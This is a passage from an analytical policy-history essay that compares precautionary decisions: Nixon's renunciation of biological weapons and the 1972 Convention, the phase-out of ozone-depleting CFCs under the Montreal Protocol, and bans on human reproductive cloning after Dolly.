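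It is hard to tell how much this argument influenced Nixon. Wright thinks it may have been decisive, but she says that his precise reasons "remain obscure". Kissinger's summary of the arguments for Nixon covered nuclear deterrence, uncertain control, the risk of escalation and international law, but left out the danger that weak states would acquire cheap weapons. Meselson, who is not a neutral witness, remembers his argument as unbeatable.

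### Was "little military utility" a finding?

The first and last of these arguments seem to conflict. If biological weapons are too unreliable for the world's best-equipped army, it is odd to worry that poor countries will use them to upset the balance of power.

The United States also had evidence that the weapons worked. During the 1960s the military sprayed live agents over the Pacific near boats carrying monkeys. It also rehearsed attacks on cities with harmless substitutes, including by dropping light bulbs full of them in the New York subway. Wright concludes that the programme had produced systems able to spread lethal agents over vast areas. Henry Loomis of the US Information Agency told the October meeting that experiments had shown biological weapons would be extremely effective in any air-conditioned building. The options paper of 10 November listed uncertain control as an argument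 against lethal weapons, but according to a footnote, tests so far suggested that with large safety zones control was possible except in a strategic attack. According to *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, Nixon ended the programme just when it had "finally reached fruition".

Trials with substitute organisms could show how far a cloud would travel but not how many people would fall ill, and trials on monkeys at sea could not fully show how the weapons would affect soldiers, who might have masks or vaccines. Still, the trials made it hard to argue that the weapons did not work.

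The decision also showed signs of political convenience. The day before Nixon's advisers met, Laird complained to Kissinger that the options paper had overlooked public relations, and said that nobody could support biological warfare. Renouncing the weapons with the least military value let Nixon answer his critics while keeping chemical weapons and continuing to use tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. The National Security Council discussed both chemical and biological policy in a meeting of less than two hours on 18 November. Nixon began by calling it a subject "about which we have little real knowledge". The minutes show no discussion of the field trials.

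"Little military utility" was therefore a reasonable finding about what the United States needed, but it understated what biological weapons could do. Vannoy thought they would be highly effective against civilians, and McRae thought the military would seldom choose them. They could both be right, because a weapon that is useless for taking a beach can still be useful to a government that wants to kill people in a city and can wait for the weapon to take effect. The United States had little need for such a weapon because it already had nuclear weapons for destroying cities.

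The distinction also removes most of the conflict between the arguments. The United States lost nothing by giving up the weapons if they didn't work, and had a strong interest in keeping them rare if they did. In break-even terms, the benefit given up (B) was small on either view and the possible loss (L) was large, so the ban required little evidence about the probability of an attack. But its justification also depended on the share of the risk it would remove (e). American renunciation would make the world safer only if other countries followed, or at least did not step up their own work, and the advisers had very little evidence about that.

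The people who wanted to keep the weapons had the burden of proof. They had to describe a situation in which the country would need them, and their best answers were a landing on an island and the possibility of something unforeseen.

### From Nixon's announcement to the Convention

In his announcement on 25 November, Nixon said that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. The warning about epidemics overstated what the American stockpile could do, since anthrax, for example, rarely spreads from person to person, but it was a better argument against weapons that somebody might build later.

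The order behind the announcement, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), renounced both lethal and incapacitating biological weapons and limited future work to defence, but permitted research into offensive methods where defence required it. Vannoy had insisted that nobody could test a defence without a weapon. McRae answered that defensive research could leave out the engineering needed for rapid production. Wright points out that, under the order, whether research was allowed depended on its motive, which left a grey area where the same experiment could serve offence or defence.

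Nixon had not mentioned toxins, which are poisons that living things make. The military had 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin. DuBridge and a member of Kissinger's staff wanted to classify toxins as chemicals because a toxin, unlike a bacterium, cannot reproduce. That classification would have allowed the military to keep them. The Joint Chiefs wanted to reserve the right to stockpile toxins whether they came from bacteria or chemical synthesis, although the country could not yet synthesize them.

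In February 1970 Nixon renounced toxin weapons however they were made. Meselson had written a paper for Kissinger that discussed technical matters such as the weight of artillery shells. It also had a section on the President's authority and credibility, built around a *Washington Post* writer's question about how Nixon could renounce nerve gas only to accept botulism. Meselson says Kissinger later told him that only this part had mattered to Nixon. The claim rests on Meselson's recollection of a conversation, but it fits the rest of the record. The scientific classification supported keeping toxins as an option, and Nixon banned them anyway because an exception would have looked bad.

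Britain had proposed an international treaty against biological weapons in July 1969. The Soviet Union and its allies wanted one treaty to cover chemical weapons too, and the talks in Geneva stalled until Moscow changed its position in the spring of 1971. Wright thinks Nixon's renunciation may have helped by showing that the United States was willing to negotiate. Governments began signing the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, and it came into force in 1975.

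The Convention forbids its members to develop, produce or keep biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Lawyers call this a general-purpose criterion. Because it doesn't rely on a list of forbidden organisms, it covers organisms that nobody had thought of in 1972. It lets a vaccine factory grow anthrax bacteria, and it does not stop civilian experiments that enhance pathogens, provided that they have a peaceful purpose. Compliance is hard to inspect because the same bacteria can be kept for peaceful or hostile purposes, so an inspector has to judge what they are for.

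The treaty provided for no inspectors. Governments could take a complaint to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In October 1969, before the United States accepted the treaty, Vannoy said that without on-site inspections it had "zero capability" to tell whether another country could produce the weapons, and the CIA's representative agreed. Kissinger added that it would be even harder to tell whether a plant was for attack or defence. But another official observed that once the United States had decided to limit itself anyway, it could support the treaty for whatever it gained from others. Verification seemed less important because officials believed the weapons had little value.

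### Finding out whether countries complied

The Soviet Union signed the Convention and broke it. After the Cold War, the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the offensive programme had continued throughout, as New Paradigms Forum's *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future* notes. American intelligence analysts were already suspicious in February 1969, when they could find no satisfactory peaceful explanation for Soviet work on spreading botulinum toxin through the air. But they said they had too little evidence to estimate which agents the Soviet Union might have, or how much.

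In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Wampler calls it the deadliest accident in any biological warfare programme of the Cold War. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while the United States suspected a leak from a military laboratory but could not investigate on site. Meselson and other scientists investigated in the city in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. They found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military site and that farm animals had died farther along the same line, a pattern that a cloud of spores would produce but contaminated meat would not.

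Sverdlovsk showed that, years after the Convention came into force, the Soviet military was handling anthrax in a form that could kill people across a city. It also confirmed that airborne anthrax could be deadly over long distances, contrary to the more dismissive claims of 1969. Nixon had neither fact, but he didn't need them to decide whether the United States wanted the weapons, because he could rely on American records and his advisers' judgment. Learning whether the Soviet Union had given them up required access to closed sites and evidence of what the people there intended.

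American compliance was not complete either. In 1975 a Senate investigation found that the CIA had kept a small store of biological agents and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax, despite Nixon's orders. Wampler describes the store as capable of sickening or killing millions of people, which shows that a stockpile's weight is a poor guide to the harm it could do. The Senate could uncover this breach because it could question CIA officials in public, a power no outsider had over the Soviet programme. Wampler suggests that revelations like this one, together with the room left for defensive research, encouraged Soviet suspicions that the United States had never ended its own programme.

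The Soviet violation greatly reduced the benefits of the ban, but didn't make American renunciation a mistake. The United States had given up weapons it had little use for, and its nuclear forces still deterred an attack. The more serious risk was complacency. In 1970 Laird planned to cut annual spending on biological research from about $20 million to $10 million, and Wright reports that support for chemical and biological research kept falling until 1975. A government that accepts an unverifiable ban has good reason to maintain its defences and intelligence work, because it may be wrong about what others are doing.

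Governments later tried to add inspections to the Convention. The United States rejected the resulting draft in 2001, citing doubts that it could detect cheating and concerns about defensive research and commercial secrets. Meselson blames the drug industry's trade association for assuming that inspections would hurt its members. Roy Vagelos, who had run Merck, told him that the drug company would have welcomed inspectors in its factories, since competitors could learn little there that patents did not already protect. But Vagelos would have kept them out of the research laboratories, so inspections on his terms would have covered production but not early weapons development.

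## Ozone-depleting chemicals, 1974 to 1992

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were harder to give up than the weapons Nixon had renounced. The United States hardly needed those weapons, but people all over the world relied on CFCs in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam. Yet the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978 based on a theory that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, seven years before scientists reported serious damage.

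### How CFCs destroy ozone

CFCs are compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon. Industry liked them because they don't burn, have little toxicity and react with almost nothing. Their stability also lets them reach the stratosphere, the layer of air between roughly 10 and 50 kilometres up, where ozone absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Rain, sunlight or chemical reactions remove most pollutants from the lower air. But CFCs hardly dissolve in water, aren't broken down by sunlight near the ground, and don't react with the gases that break down other pollutants. They stay in the air until slow mixing carries them upwards.

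Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out in 1974 what happens there. At heights of 20 to 40 kilometres, CFCs encounter short-wave ultraviolet light that never gets to the ground. The light splits off a chlorine atom (Cl), which destroys ozone (O₃) in two steps:

1. **Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.** The chlorine takes an oxygen atom from the ozone, leaving ordinary oxygen and chlorine monoxide (ClO).
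2. **ClO + O → Cl + O₂.** A free oxygen atom pulls that oxygen away again, which releases the chlorine.

Together the two steps turn an ozone molecule and a free oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen. The chlorine atom comes out unchanged and can start again. Sometimes it reacts with methane instead and forms hydrogen chloride, which doesn't harm ozone, but hydroxyl (OH) can free the chlorine again. According to a Columbia University teaching slide, each chlorine atom destroys about 10,000 ozone molecules in total.

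Molina and Rowland calculated that the two main CFCs would last 40 to 150 years in the atmosphere. If production stayed at its 1972 rate, the amount in the air would eventually reach 10 to 30 times the level of the early 1970s. They also warned that any damage would keep growing for some time after people noticed it, because CFCs take years to drift up to the ozone, and that recovery could take as long as the chemicals last. Their first paper gave no percentage for the loss of ozone. *The Hole Story* (1992), a sceptical article in the American libertarian magazine *Reason*, credits them with a forecast of 7 to 13% over a century.

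Measurements already supported one part of the argument. The quantity of CFCs in the lower atmosphere roughly matched all that industry had ever made, which suggested that nothing there was removing them. The rest of the argument relied on laboratory chemistry and a simple model of how air mixes. Nobody had yet found CFCs or chlorine monoxide in the stratosphere or seen ozone decline, and the amount of hydroxyl was largely a guess. The omission that later turned out to matter most was that Molina and Rowland had considered only reactions between gases, since scientists knew almost nothing about chlorine reactions on the surfaces of particles.

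### The aerosol ban of 1978

The Federal Council for Science and Technology published a US government task force's report on the theory in 1975, but left the final answers to the National Academy of Sciences. Meanwhile, balloon measurements showed that CFCs had reached the stratosphere and that their concentration fell with height, as the theory predicted.

The Academy reported on 13 September 1976. It confirmed the risk and thought that some regulation was "almost certain to be necessary at some time", but it advised the government to wait for up to two years while scientists reduced the uncertainties. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decided within a month not to wait. Hoffmann and Klauder explain in *Fluorocarbons*, the agency's environmental impact statement, that the commissioner agreed more research would be useful but refused to delay because the uses were mostly conveniences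 that offered "negligible benefit" and posed a long-term risk to health and the climate.

This is effectively break-even reasoning, and the ban cost little. Deodorant makers could switch to pumps, roll-on sticks or other propellants. The FDA expected the change to cause no unavoidable environmental damage, and it expected some replacements to save energy and packaging. The agency also considered a milder warning label and a much harsher ban on all uses of CFCs. The same evidence did not support the wider ban because the CFCs in refrigerators had no such easy replacement.

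In 1977, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere and endanger public health. Under this standard, the agency could act on a prediction without waiting for measured ozone loss. The final rules of March 1978 covered nonessential sprays and exempted some uses, such as asthma inhalers.

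Canada, Sweden and Norway also restricted aerosols. According to the chronology in the University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC's*, the European Community settled in 1979 for a voluntary agreement to limit production.

### Estimates that rose and fell

The Academy kept revising its figures, partly because the Clean Air Act required federal agencies to report to Congress on the subject every two years. The preface to the National Research Council's *Causes and Effects of Stratospheric Ozone Reduction* (1982), written by committees of the Academy's research arm, lists six earlier reports on ozone and related subjects since 1975. These were the central estimates of the ozone that would eventually disappear if CFC releases continued at a roughly constant rate:

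| Year of report | Estimated eventual loss | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 7.5% | First full estimate for CFCs |
| 1979 | 16.5% | New measurements implied more hydroxyl, which frees chlorine |
| 1982 | 5 to 9% | Further measurements implied less hydroxyl in the lower stratosphere |
| 1984 | 2 to 4% | More revisions to reaction rates |

Jacobs reported in *New assessments of ozone depletion* (1980) that half of the predicted 16.5% loss was expected within 30 years. He also described a British government report that questioned the significance of such estimates, given how little was known about ozone. The doubt was reasonable, because a few laboratory measurements of reaction rates had more than doubled the estimate, and a few more later cut it to well under a third of its peak.

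Observations couldn't settle the matter either. In November 1979, scientists advising the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) estimated that ozone would eventually fall by about 15%. According to the same models, it should already have fallen by about 2%, but instruments could not detect so small a change, and nobody had seen a decline that they could attribute to human activity. This was consistent with the theory, but also with there being no damage.

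Critics emphasized these swings. Reason complained that predictions "fluctuated wildly" and reported that by 1984 the Academy thought total ozone might increase. That result came from scenarios in which carbon dioxide and methane also kept rising, which tended to offset the effect of CFCs on total ozone. The Academy still expected CFCs themselves to destroy ozone.

The lower estimates came just as further restrictions were becoming more expensive. Americans had already given up most CFC sprays, so further cuts would affect refrigeration, foam and the cleaning of electronic parts. The likely loss (L) had fallen and the benefit at stake (B) had risen, and both changes raised the break-even probability. In 1980 EPA announced that it was considering limits on these other uses, but it adopted none.

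### Vienna and the ozone hole

Governments signed the Vienna Convention in March 1985, when the Academy's estimate was at its lowest. It committed them to cooperate on research and exchange information but set no limits on CFCs, which was proportionate to the evidence available that month. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries had wanted other countries to ban aerosols, as they had. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, which its own factories could meet easily. Each side was proposing a measure that would cost it little. They agreed to keep negotiating toward a binding protocol.

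Two months later, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey published measurements from Halley Bay, their station on the Antarctic coast. October ozone levels above the station had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s, mostly since the mid-1970s. No model had predicted such a drop. Farman and his colleagues suggested that chlorine was responsible.

Scientists rechecked the satellite records, which confirmed the ozone loss over Antarctica, according to an account from the National Academies. By 1987 researchers knew that October ozone there was more than 50% below its 1979 value, and that as much as 95% had disappeared at heights of 15 to 20 kilometres. Scientists had now observed ozone depletion, which had previously been only a forecast, but the observations did not establish its cause.

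Scientists proposed three explanations. Some blamed chlorine. Others thought a change in the winds was lifting ozone-poor air from below, and still others thought the active sun of around 1980 had produced extra nitrogen compounds that destroyed ozone. The chlorine explanation had an obvious problem, because the two-step cycle needs free oxygen atoms, which are scarce in the lower stratosphere during the polar spring.

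Susan Solomon, an atmospheric chemist, and several others proposed an explanation for the Antarctic ozone loss in 1986. In the dark of the Antarctic winter, the stratosphere gets cold enough for thin clouds to form. Hydrogen chloride and another chlorine compound, neither of which destroys ozone, react on the cloud particles and release chlorine gas, which the first spring sunlight splits into atoms. Molina and Rowland had been unable to include these surface reactions in their analysis. Laboratory work soon showed how the chlorine could keep destroying ozone without free oxygen atoms. Two molecules of chlorine monoxide join, and sunlight breaks the pair apart and releases both chlorine atoms.

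### What negotiators knew in Montreal

In 1986, Solomon led an expedition to Antarctica that found unusual chlorine chemistry in the spring air and strengthened the case against CFCs. Supporters of the wind theory were not convinced. In August and September 1987, research aircraft flew into the hole from Punta Arenas in southern Chile to measure its chemistry directly. On 16 September, one of them recorded chlorine monoxide rising steeply at the edge of the hole, in the same places that ozone fell.

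Governments signed the Montreal Protocol that same day, two weeks before the scientists released their preliminary findings on 30 September. The negotiators knew that the hole existed and that chlorine was a leading suspected cause, but they did not have the measurements that largely settled whether it was responsible. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, maintained afterwards that the negotiators did not take the hole into account because nobody could yet explain it. The hole probably had some influence, since it had alarmed the public and shown that the stratosphere could change quickly, but the argument for the treaty did not depend on it.

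The negotiators relied mainly on models of the whole atmosphere. *Model Predictions*, a chapter in a 1985 international assessment, notes that scientists had been modelling the stratosphere in increasing detail for more than a dozen years and that the two main CFCs remained the chief concern. The low Academy estimates assumed constant releases, but production was growing again, and by the mid-1980s growth in other uses had cancelled much of the reduction from the aerosol bans. Modellers who met in Würzburg, West Germany, in April 1987 ran the same scenarios through their different models and agreed that continued growth would cause substantial ozone losses. Agreement between models is weaker evidence than a measurement, especially when all of them lack the same reactions, but it was stronger than the single, shifting estimate of earlier years.

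The result was a compromise between American proposals for a near-total phase-out and European reluctance to go much beyond a freeze. Industrial countries had to freeze their consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut it to 20% below that level from 1993 and 50% below from 1998. They also had to freeze consumption of halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Halons contain bromine, which destroys ozone even more efficiently than the chlorine in CFCs. Developing countries with low consumption could delay these limits by ten years. Members could not buy the chemicals from countries outside the agreement, which made it harder to move production there.

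### How the cuts became a ban

A 50% cut was a reasonable compromise, but it would not have stopped the gases from accumulating. The eventual concentration of a gas that lasts this long is proportional to the rate of release. On Molina and Rowland's figures, halving the 1972 rate would still have let concentrations climb to between 5 and 15 times their early-1970s level. If chlorine was already opening a hole over Antarctica, only a near-complete halt to emissions would let it close.

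The Montreal Protocol required its members to review its limits at least every four years, starting in 1990, using reports from panels of experts. A two-thirds majority that represented at least half of the members' consumption of the listed chemicals could then tighten the limits on any of them. The new limits bound all members, including those that had voted against them, and governments did not have to ratify each change. Adding a chemical to the list did require ratification.

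In March 1988, before the first review, the Ozone Trends Panel, a NASA-led group of more than 100 scientists, published its reanalysis of ground and satellite records. After allowing for natural cycles, it found that ozone over the middle latitudes of the northern hemisphere had fallen by 1.7 to 3% between 1969 and 1986, with larger losses in winter. Hundreds of millions of people lived in these latitudes. The panel also concluded that chlorine from human-made chemicals was the main cause of the Antarctic hole.

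| Agreement | Limit on CFCs in industrial countries | Main evidence since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, September 1987 | 50% cut from 1998 | Models with growing releases; an unexplained hole |
| London, June 1990 | Complete phase-out by 2000 | Chlorine identified as the cause of the hole; losses over the northern hemisphere |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | Complete phase-out by 1996 | Losses in spring and summer as well as winter |

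The timing of the ozone losses mattered in 1992 because they occurred in spring and summer, when people spend more time in the sun. The London meeting added other chlorine compounds to the list of controlled chemicals and set up a fund to help developing countries pay for the switch to substitutes, which persuaded China and India to join.

By 1992, the burden of proof had largely shifted from regulators to the companies that used CFCs. In 1976 the FDA had to explain why it would not wait for more research. After the Copenhagen phase-out, a company that wanted to keep using newly made CFCs needed the Montreal Protocol's members to agree that the use was essential to health, safety or the functioning of society and that no acceptable alternative existed. Asthma inhalers were one of the few uses that met this test, and they did so for years.

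### Costs, substitutes and DuPont

The expected economic benefits of limits far exceeded the costs. EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988), issued with the US rules implementing the Protocol, estimated the benefits to the United States through 2075 in the trillions of dollars, largely from avoided deaths from skin cancer, and the costs in the tens of billions. White House economists had reached a similar conclusion during the 1987 negotiations. Most of the benefits lay decades ahead, so the totals depend heavily on how much weight an analyst gives to people not yet born. Still, the estimated benefits exceeded the costs by more than a hundred to one, so even a 1% chance that EPA's forecasts were right would have been enough to justify the treaty.

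EPA also examined a case in which the United States acted alone, and estimated that the country would have paid about as much for less than half of the benefit. Industry had been making this argument for some time. In November 1986, Richard Barnett, who chaired the CFC industry's lobbying group, wrote a newspaper article titled "The U.S. Can't Do the Job All Alone", which is cited in *The Parrot and the Igloo Notes*, the source notes to a history of climate denial. His objection was reasonable, and a treaty was the way to address it.

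The cost of a ban depended mostly on substitutes. The chemical company DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, promised in the mid-1970s to stop if credible evidence showed that they threatened health, and it began looking for replacements. It largely gave up the search around 1980, when the estimates were uncertain and no further rules were expected. Its candidates would have cost several times as much as CFCs, and nobody would buy them while CFCs remained legal. In 1986 the company changed course, supported international limits on the growth of CFCs, and said that substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them.

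DuPont still opposed a phase-out. Three US senators reminded its chairman, Richard Heckert, of the company's old promise, and on 4 March 1988 he replied that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. The Ozone Trends Panel reported on 15 March, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

Some critics attribute this to profit, since the treaty promised a large market for whoever had the best replacements. That fits the shift of 1986 fairly well, but it doesn't explain why the company refused a phase-out in early March and accepted one three weeks later, when the main change was in the evidence. Probably both mattered, and the prospect of selling substitutes made the evidence easier to accept.

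The replacements also had drawbacks. Many companies first switched to hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which break down sooner but still carry some chlorine to the stratosphere. The Copenhagen meeting set a slower timetable for phasing them out. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) contain no chlorine, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to cut them too.

### Was it reasonable to wait?

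Industry had a better case for waiting than its critics allowed, since they often saw it only as a delaying tactic. Nobody had measured any ozone loss, and the estimates kept changing. A short delay also seemed likely to do little damage, because on the Academy's 1979 figures ozone would decline by a little more than a quarter of a percentage point a year. A few more years of research could spare consumers the cost of replacing useful chemicals that might turn out to be harmless.

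Later events supported part of this argument. The models were unreliable, and a complete ban in 1978 would have been expensive because there was no good substitute for the refrigerants. But the argument depended on research bringing the estimates steadily closer to the truth. A regulator who waited the two years that the Academy recommended would soon have faced a much higher estimate, and one who waited until 1984 would have found the lowest of all, a year before the news from Halley Bay. The models left out a whole kind of chemistry that mattered in Antarctica, so they understated the danger.

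Waiting for measured damage was also more harmful than it seemed. The UNEP estimate implied that ozone could fall by 2% before anyone could detect the loss, and the CFCs already in the air would go on destroying it for decades afterwards. Industry was right that there were no substitutes, but this was partly because firms had no reason to develop them until governments threatened to act.

The mixture of early and late action was fairly well justified. A forecast justified banning uses that people barely needed, and stronger evidence later justified giving up the valuable ones. The response was weakest in the early 1980s, when a modest limit on growth would have kept the search for substitutes going.

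In *Doomsday Déjà vu*, published by a free-market think tank, Lieberman objects to using the Montreal Protocol as a precedent for climate treaties because they would demand far greater sacrifices. He is right about the difference in cost. A handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could sell the replacements. He also treats the threat from climate change as unproven, which is a much weaker objection.

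### Recovery

Cheating on the Montreal Protocol is easier to detect than cheating on the Biological Weapons Convention, because CFCs from a secret factory end up in air that anyone can sample. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Researchers used measurements from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

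Chlorine and bromine are declining slowly, as expected from their long lifetimes. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and UNEP sponsor a scientific assessment every four years. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if current policies continue. Since about 2000, ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third, relative to their levels before the hole. The next assessment, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due in full at the end of 2026.

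The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of the trend. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, with a maximum loss of 36.7 million tons of ozone, over a quarter below the average for 1990 to 2010. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, covering an average of 25 million square kilometres at the height of the season. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, NOAA (2026), attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that traps cold air over Antarctica. If ozone-depleting chemicals had been at their 2000 levels, the same weather would have produced a hole up to about 3.5 million square kilometres larger. NOAA's scientists still expect the ozone layer to recover later this century.

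Recovery may take longer than the 2022 dates suggest. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research indicating that space debris and leaks of ozone-depleting feedstocks (chemicals used to make other products) could delay recovery by up to a decade, into the 2070s. The Protocol exempts feedstocks from its limits because its drafters expected factories to use them up almost completely.

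## Human reproductive cloning, 1997 to 2005

American regulators acted on CFCs before anyone had measured a loss of ozone, but when governments moved against human cloning, scientists had already recorded a great deal of harm, though only in animals. In February 1997 a Scottish team announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult ewe's cell. Within days President Bill Clinton barred federal funding for attempts to clone people the same way and gave the National Bioethics Advisory Commission 90 days to report on the ethical and legal issues.

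### How cloning works and why it fails

The team that cloned Dolly used somatic cell nuclear transfer. A somatic cell is any body cell other than eggs, sperm and the cells that produce them. The team removed the chromosomes from an unfertilized sheep egg and placed an udder cell, with its own full set of chromosomes, beside it. Electric pulses fused the two and started the egg developing. The embryos grew for six days in the tied-off oviduct of another sheep, and the team then transferred those that had developed well enough into surrogate ewes.

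Wilmut, Schnieke and colleagues (1997), in *Viable offspring derived from fetal and adult mammalian cells*, reported that 277 fused eggs yielded 29 embryos fit to transfer. They put these into 13 ewes, one of which had a single lamb. About nine in ten of the failures were eggs or embryos lost in the first week, before any ewe was pregnant. The later losses are more worrying for human cloning. In the whole experiment, which also used cells from a fetus and an embryo, 62% of fetuses died, compared with about 6% after natural mating. One of the eight lambs born alive died within minutes.

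An adult cell uses only some of its genes, and chemical marks help keep the others switched off. A cloned embryo has a few days to undo the udder cell's pattern of gene activity and turn on the genes an embryo needs, a process called reprogramming. Eggs and sperm prepare for this over the much longer time they take to form.

Imprinting is another problem. Perhaps a hundred or more human genes carry marks that depend on which parent the gene came from, and an embryo needs both the maternal and the paternal set. If the donor cell has lost some of these marks, the embryo cannot replace them, because the body adds them only as eggs and sperm develop. The National Academies' *Scientific and Medical Aspects of Human Reproductive Cloning* (2002) considered errors in reprogramming and imprinting the most likely causes of defects in clones. Many imprinted genes affect growth, which may be why clones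 are often oversized and have faulty placentas. A later review, *Lessons Learned from Somatic Cell Nuclear Transfer*, traces the problems to an earlier cause, unstable DNA in the first stages of the embryo.

### What happened to the animals

Results of animal cloning varied widely. In the National Academies tables of experiments up to August 2001, one group that cloned a 13-year-old cow lost 26 of 28 fetuses. Another group lost none of its eight, although four of the calves died soon after birth. Surrogate mothers were also at risk, and in one study four of 13 pregnant cows died of complications late in pregnancy.

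Larger studies followed. *How healthy are clones and their progeny* (2007) summarized five years of commercial cattle cloning in three countries. It reported that 9% of transferred embryos became calves and 42% of the calves died within 150 days, so roughly one embryo in 20 produced a calf that lived that long. In pigs, *Factors influencing the efficiency of generating genetically engineered pigs by nuclear transfer* reported 318 piglets from 18,649 embryos. About a quarter of the piglets were stillborn, and 97 were healthy. In a small 2025 cattle study, *CD46 Gene Editing Confers Ex Vivo BVDV Resistance in Fibroblasts*, researchers transferred 33 cloned embryos, most of them gene-edited, and got two live calves, but both died within hours.

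Alan Colman, a scientist at the company that helped create Dolly, thought his colleagues were exaggerating. In *Dolly Was Lucky*, a press article reposted by Geneimprint, he cited groups in which 95 to 100% of the clones that reached birth were thriving, and he suspected that distaste for human cloning was affecting how people read the results. He was right that survivors can do well. Scientific American reported that 13 cloned sheep were as healthy as ordinary sheep at more than nine years old. But a cloned child would first have to get through the pregnancy and the early months, when most of the harm occurs.

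### Bans based on safety

In June 1997, the bioethics commission's *Recommendations of the Commission* called any attempt to create a child by cloning morally unacceptable "at this time" because the technique was unsafe. The members did not decide whether safe cloning would be wrong. They had heard from religious thinkers who considered it intrinsically immoral and from others who would allow it under strict rules. They also regarded psychological harm to the child as more speculative than physical harm. Nearly everyone could agree about safety, so the commission based its proposed ban on that. It asked Congress to include a sunset clause, which would make legislators decide after three to five years whether the ban was still needed.

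Clinton proposed a bill along these lines. Clinton (1997) said Congress would revisit the issue in five years, after a further report from the commission. Campaigners at RAFI, now called the ETC Group, replied that "a five year ban is no ban at all". They expected the law to lapse around the time commercial cloning became possible.

If safety is the only objection, though, a ban that ends when cloning becomes safe has served its purpose. RAFI's better point was that a ban with a sunset clause lapses unless Congress renews it, even if the technique is still dangerous.

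The National Academies panel of 2002 avoided this problem. It also confined itself to science and medicine, and it unanimously supported a ban on the grounds that cloning a person was "dangerous and likely to fail". It wanted legal penalties because some groups had already announced plans to clone people and would probably ignore a voluntary halt. Like the commission, the panel asked for a scientific review within five years, but its ban would stay in force in the meantime. The National Academies set two conditions for even reconsidering it:

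- a new review finds that cloning is likely to be safe and effective;
- a broad national debate suggests that the ban deserves another look.

The panel also specified what would count as evidence of safety. Abnormalities in cloned animals, including primates, would have to be no more common than with existing fertility treatments, unless researchers could show that humans were different. Scientists would also need ways to check that a human embryo's reprogramming and imprinting were normal, and to monitor embryos and fetuses for the defects seen in clones. Few other bans have had such specific conditions for lifting them. However, the panel's second condition for lifting the ban meant that the public could keep it for moral reasons even after scientists had met every safety test.

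### Why animal failures were enough

The panel treated any attempt to clone a person as research on human subjects. Such research puts the burden of proof on the researcher, who must persuade a review board that the risks are acceptable, usually with results from animals. The panel could therefore support a ban on the grounds that nobody had proved cloning would go better in people than in other mammals. It admitted that human clones might have fewer, more, or different abnormalities. This kind of uncertainty is a reason not to start a human experiment, though industry had used it as an argument for carrying on during the ozone dispute.

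People who wanted to clone humans made their case at a workshop the panel held in August 2001. They pointed out that an important growth gene is imprinted in mice but apparently not in humans, and that fertility clinics had better methods for growing embryos than animal laboratories did. They also proposed to screen embryos, offer abortions if problems appeared, and have all participants sign consent forms.

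The panel answered that clones of all five mammal species tried so far had widespread defects, which suggested a problem in basic biology that one gene could not explain. No tests existed for most of the likely errors, and many defects appeared only late in pregnancy or after birth. The child would bear the greatest risk and could not consent to it. These replies made a convincing case against going ahead in 2002, though they left open whether a better technique might solve the problem.

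A harder objection to answer is what philosophers call the non-identity problem. A cloned child with a heart defect would not have existed without cloning, so if the child's life is worth living, it is unclear that cloning made the child worse off. One response is that policy should prevent avoidable suffering even if no particular person is worse off. The objection also doesn't apply to harms to egg donors and surrogate mothers, who already exist. Cloning one person might require eggs from scores of women, or heavy hormone doses for a few.

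The ban did little harm, because few people needed cloning to have children. The commission acknowledged some "arguably compelling cases", but delaying cloning would do far less harm than banning a widely used medical treatment.

### Bans based on dignity

European governments justified banning human reproductive cloning mainly on moral grounds. The Council of Europe's *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* (1998) prohibits any intervention intended to create a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead. Its preamble mentions medical, psychological and social difficulties but puts the most emphasis on human dignity. The protocol allows no exceptions and has no expiry date or special review clause, although a country can withdraw by giving notice.

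In a commentary published with the treaty, the Council of Europe argued that cloning threatens identity, because somebody else would decide a person's genetic make-up in advance, and dignity, because it treats people as instruments. Better technique could not overcome these objections. The Council added that even a hypothetical case that seemed to avoid treating people as instruments would not be enough to justify cloning.

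Identical twins are an obvious difficulty for the Council's argument, since they share their genes without any loss of dignity. The Council answers that nobody designs twins, and that it objects to the deliberate choice. This position is coherent, but parents already make many choices that shape their children, and the Council needed to explain why this one is different in kind. The Council also comes close to treating genes as destiny when it claims that random genes give people more freedom. The National Academies panel noted that clones would not be exact replicas, because people with the same genes still develop differently.

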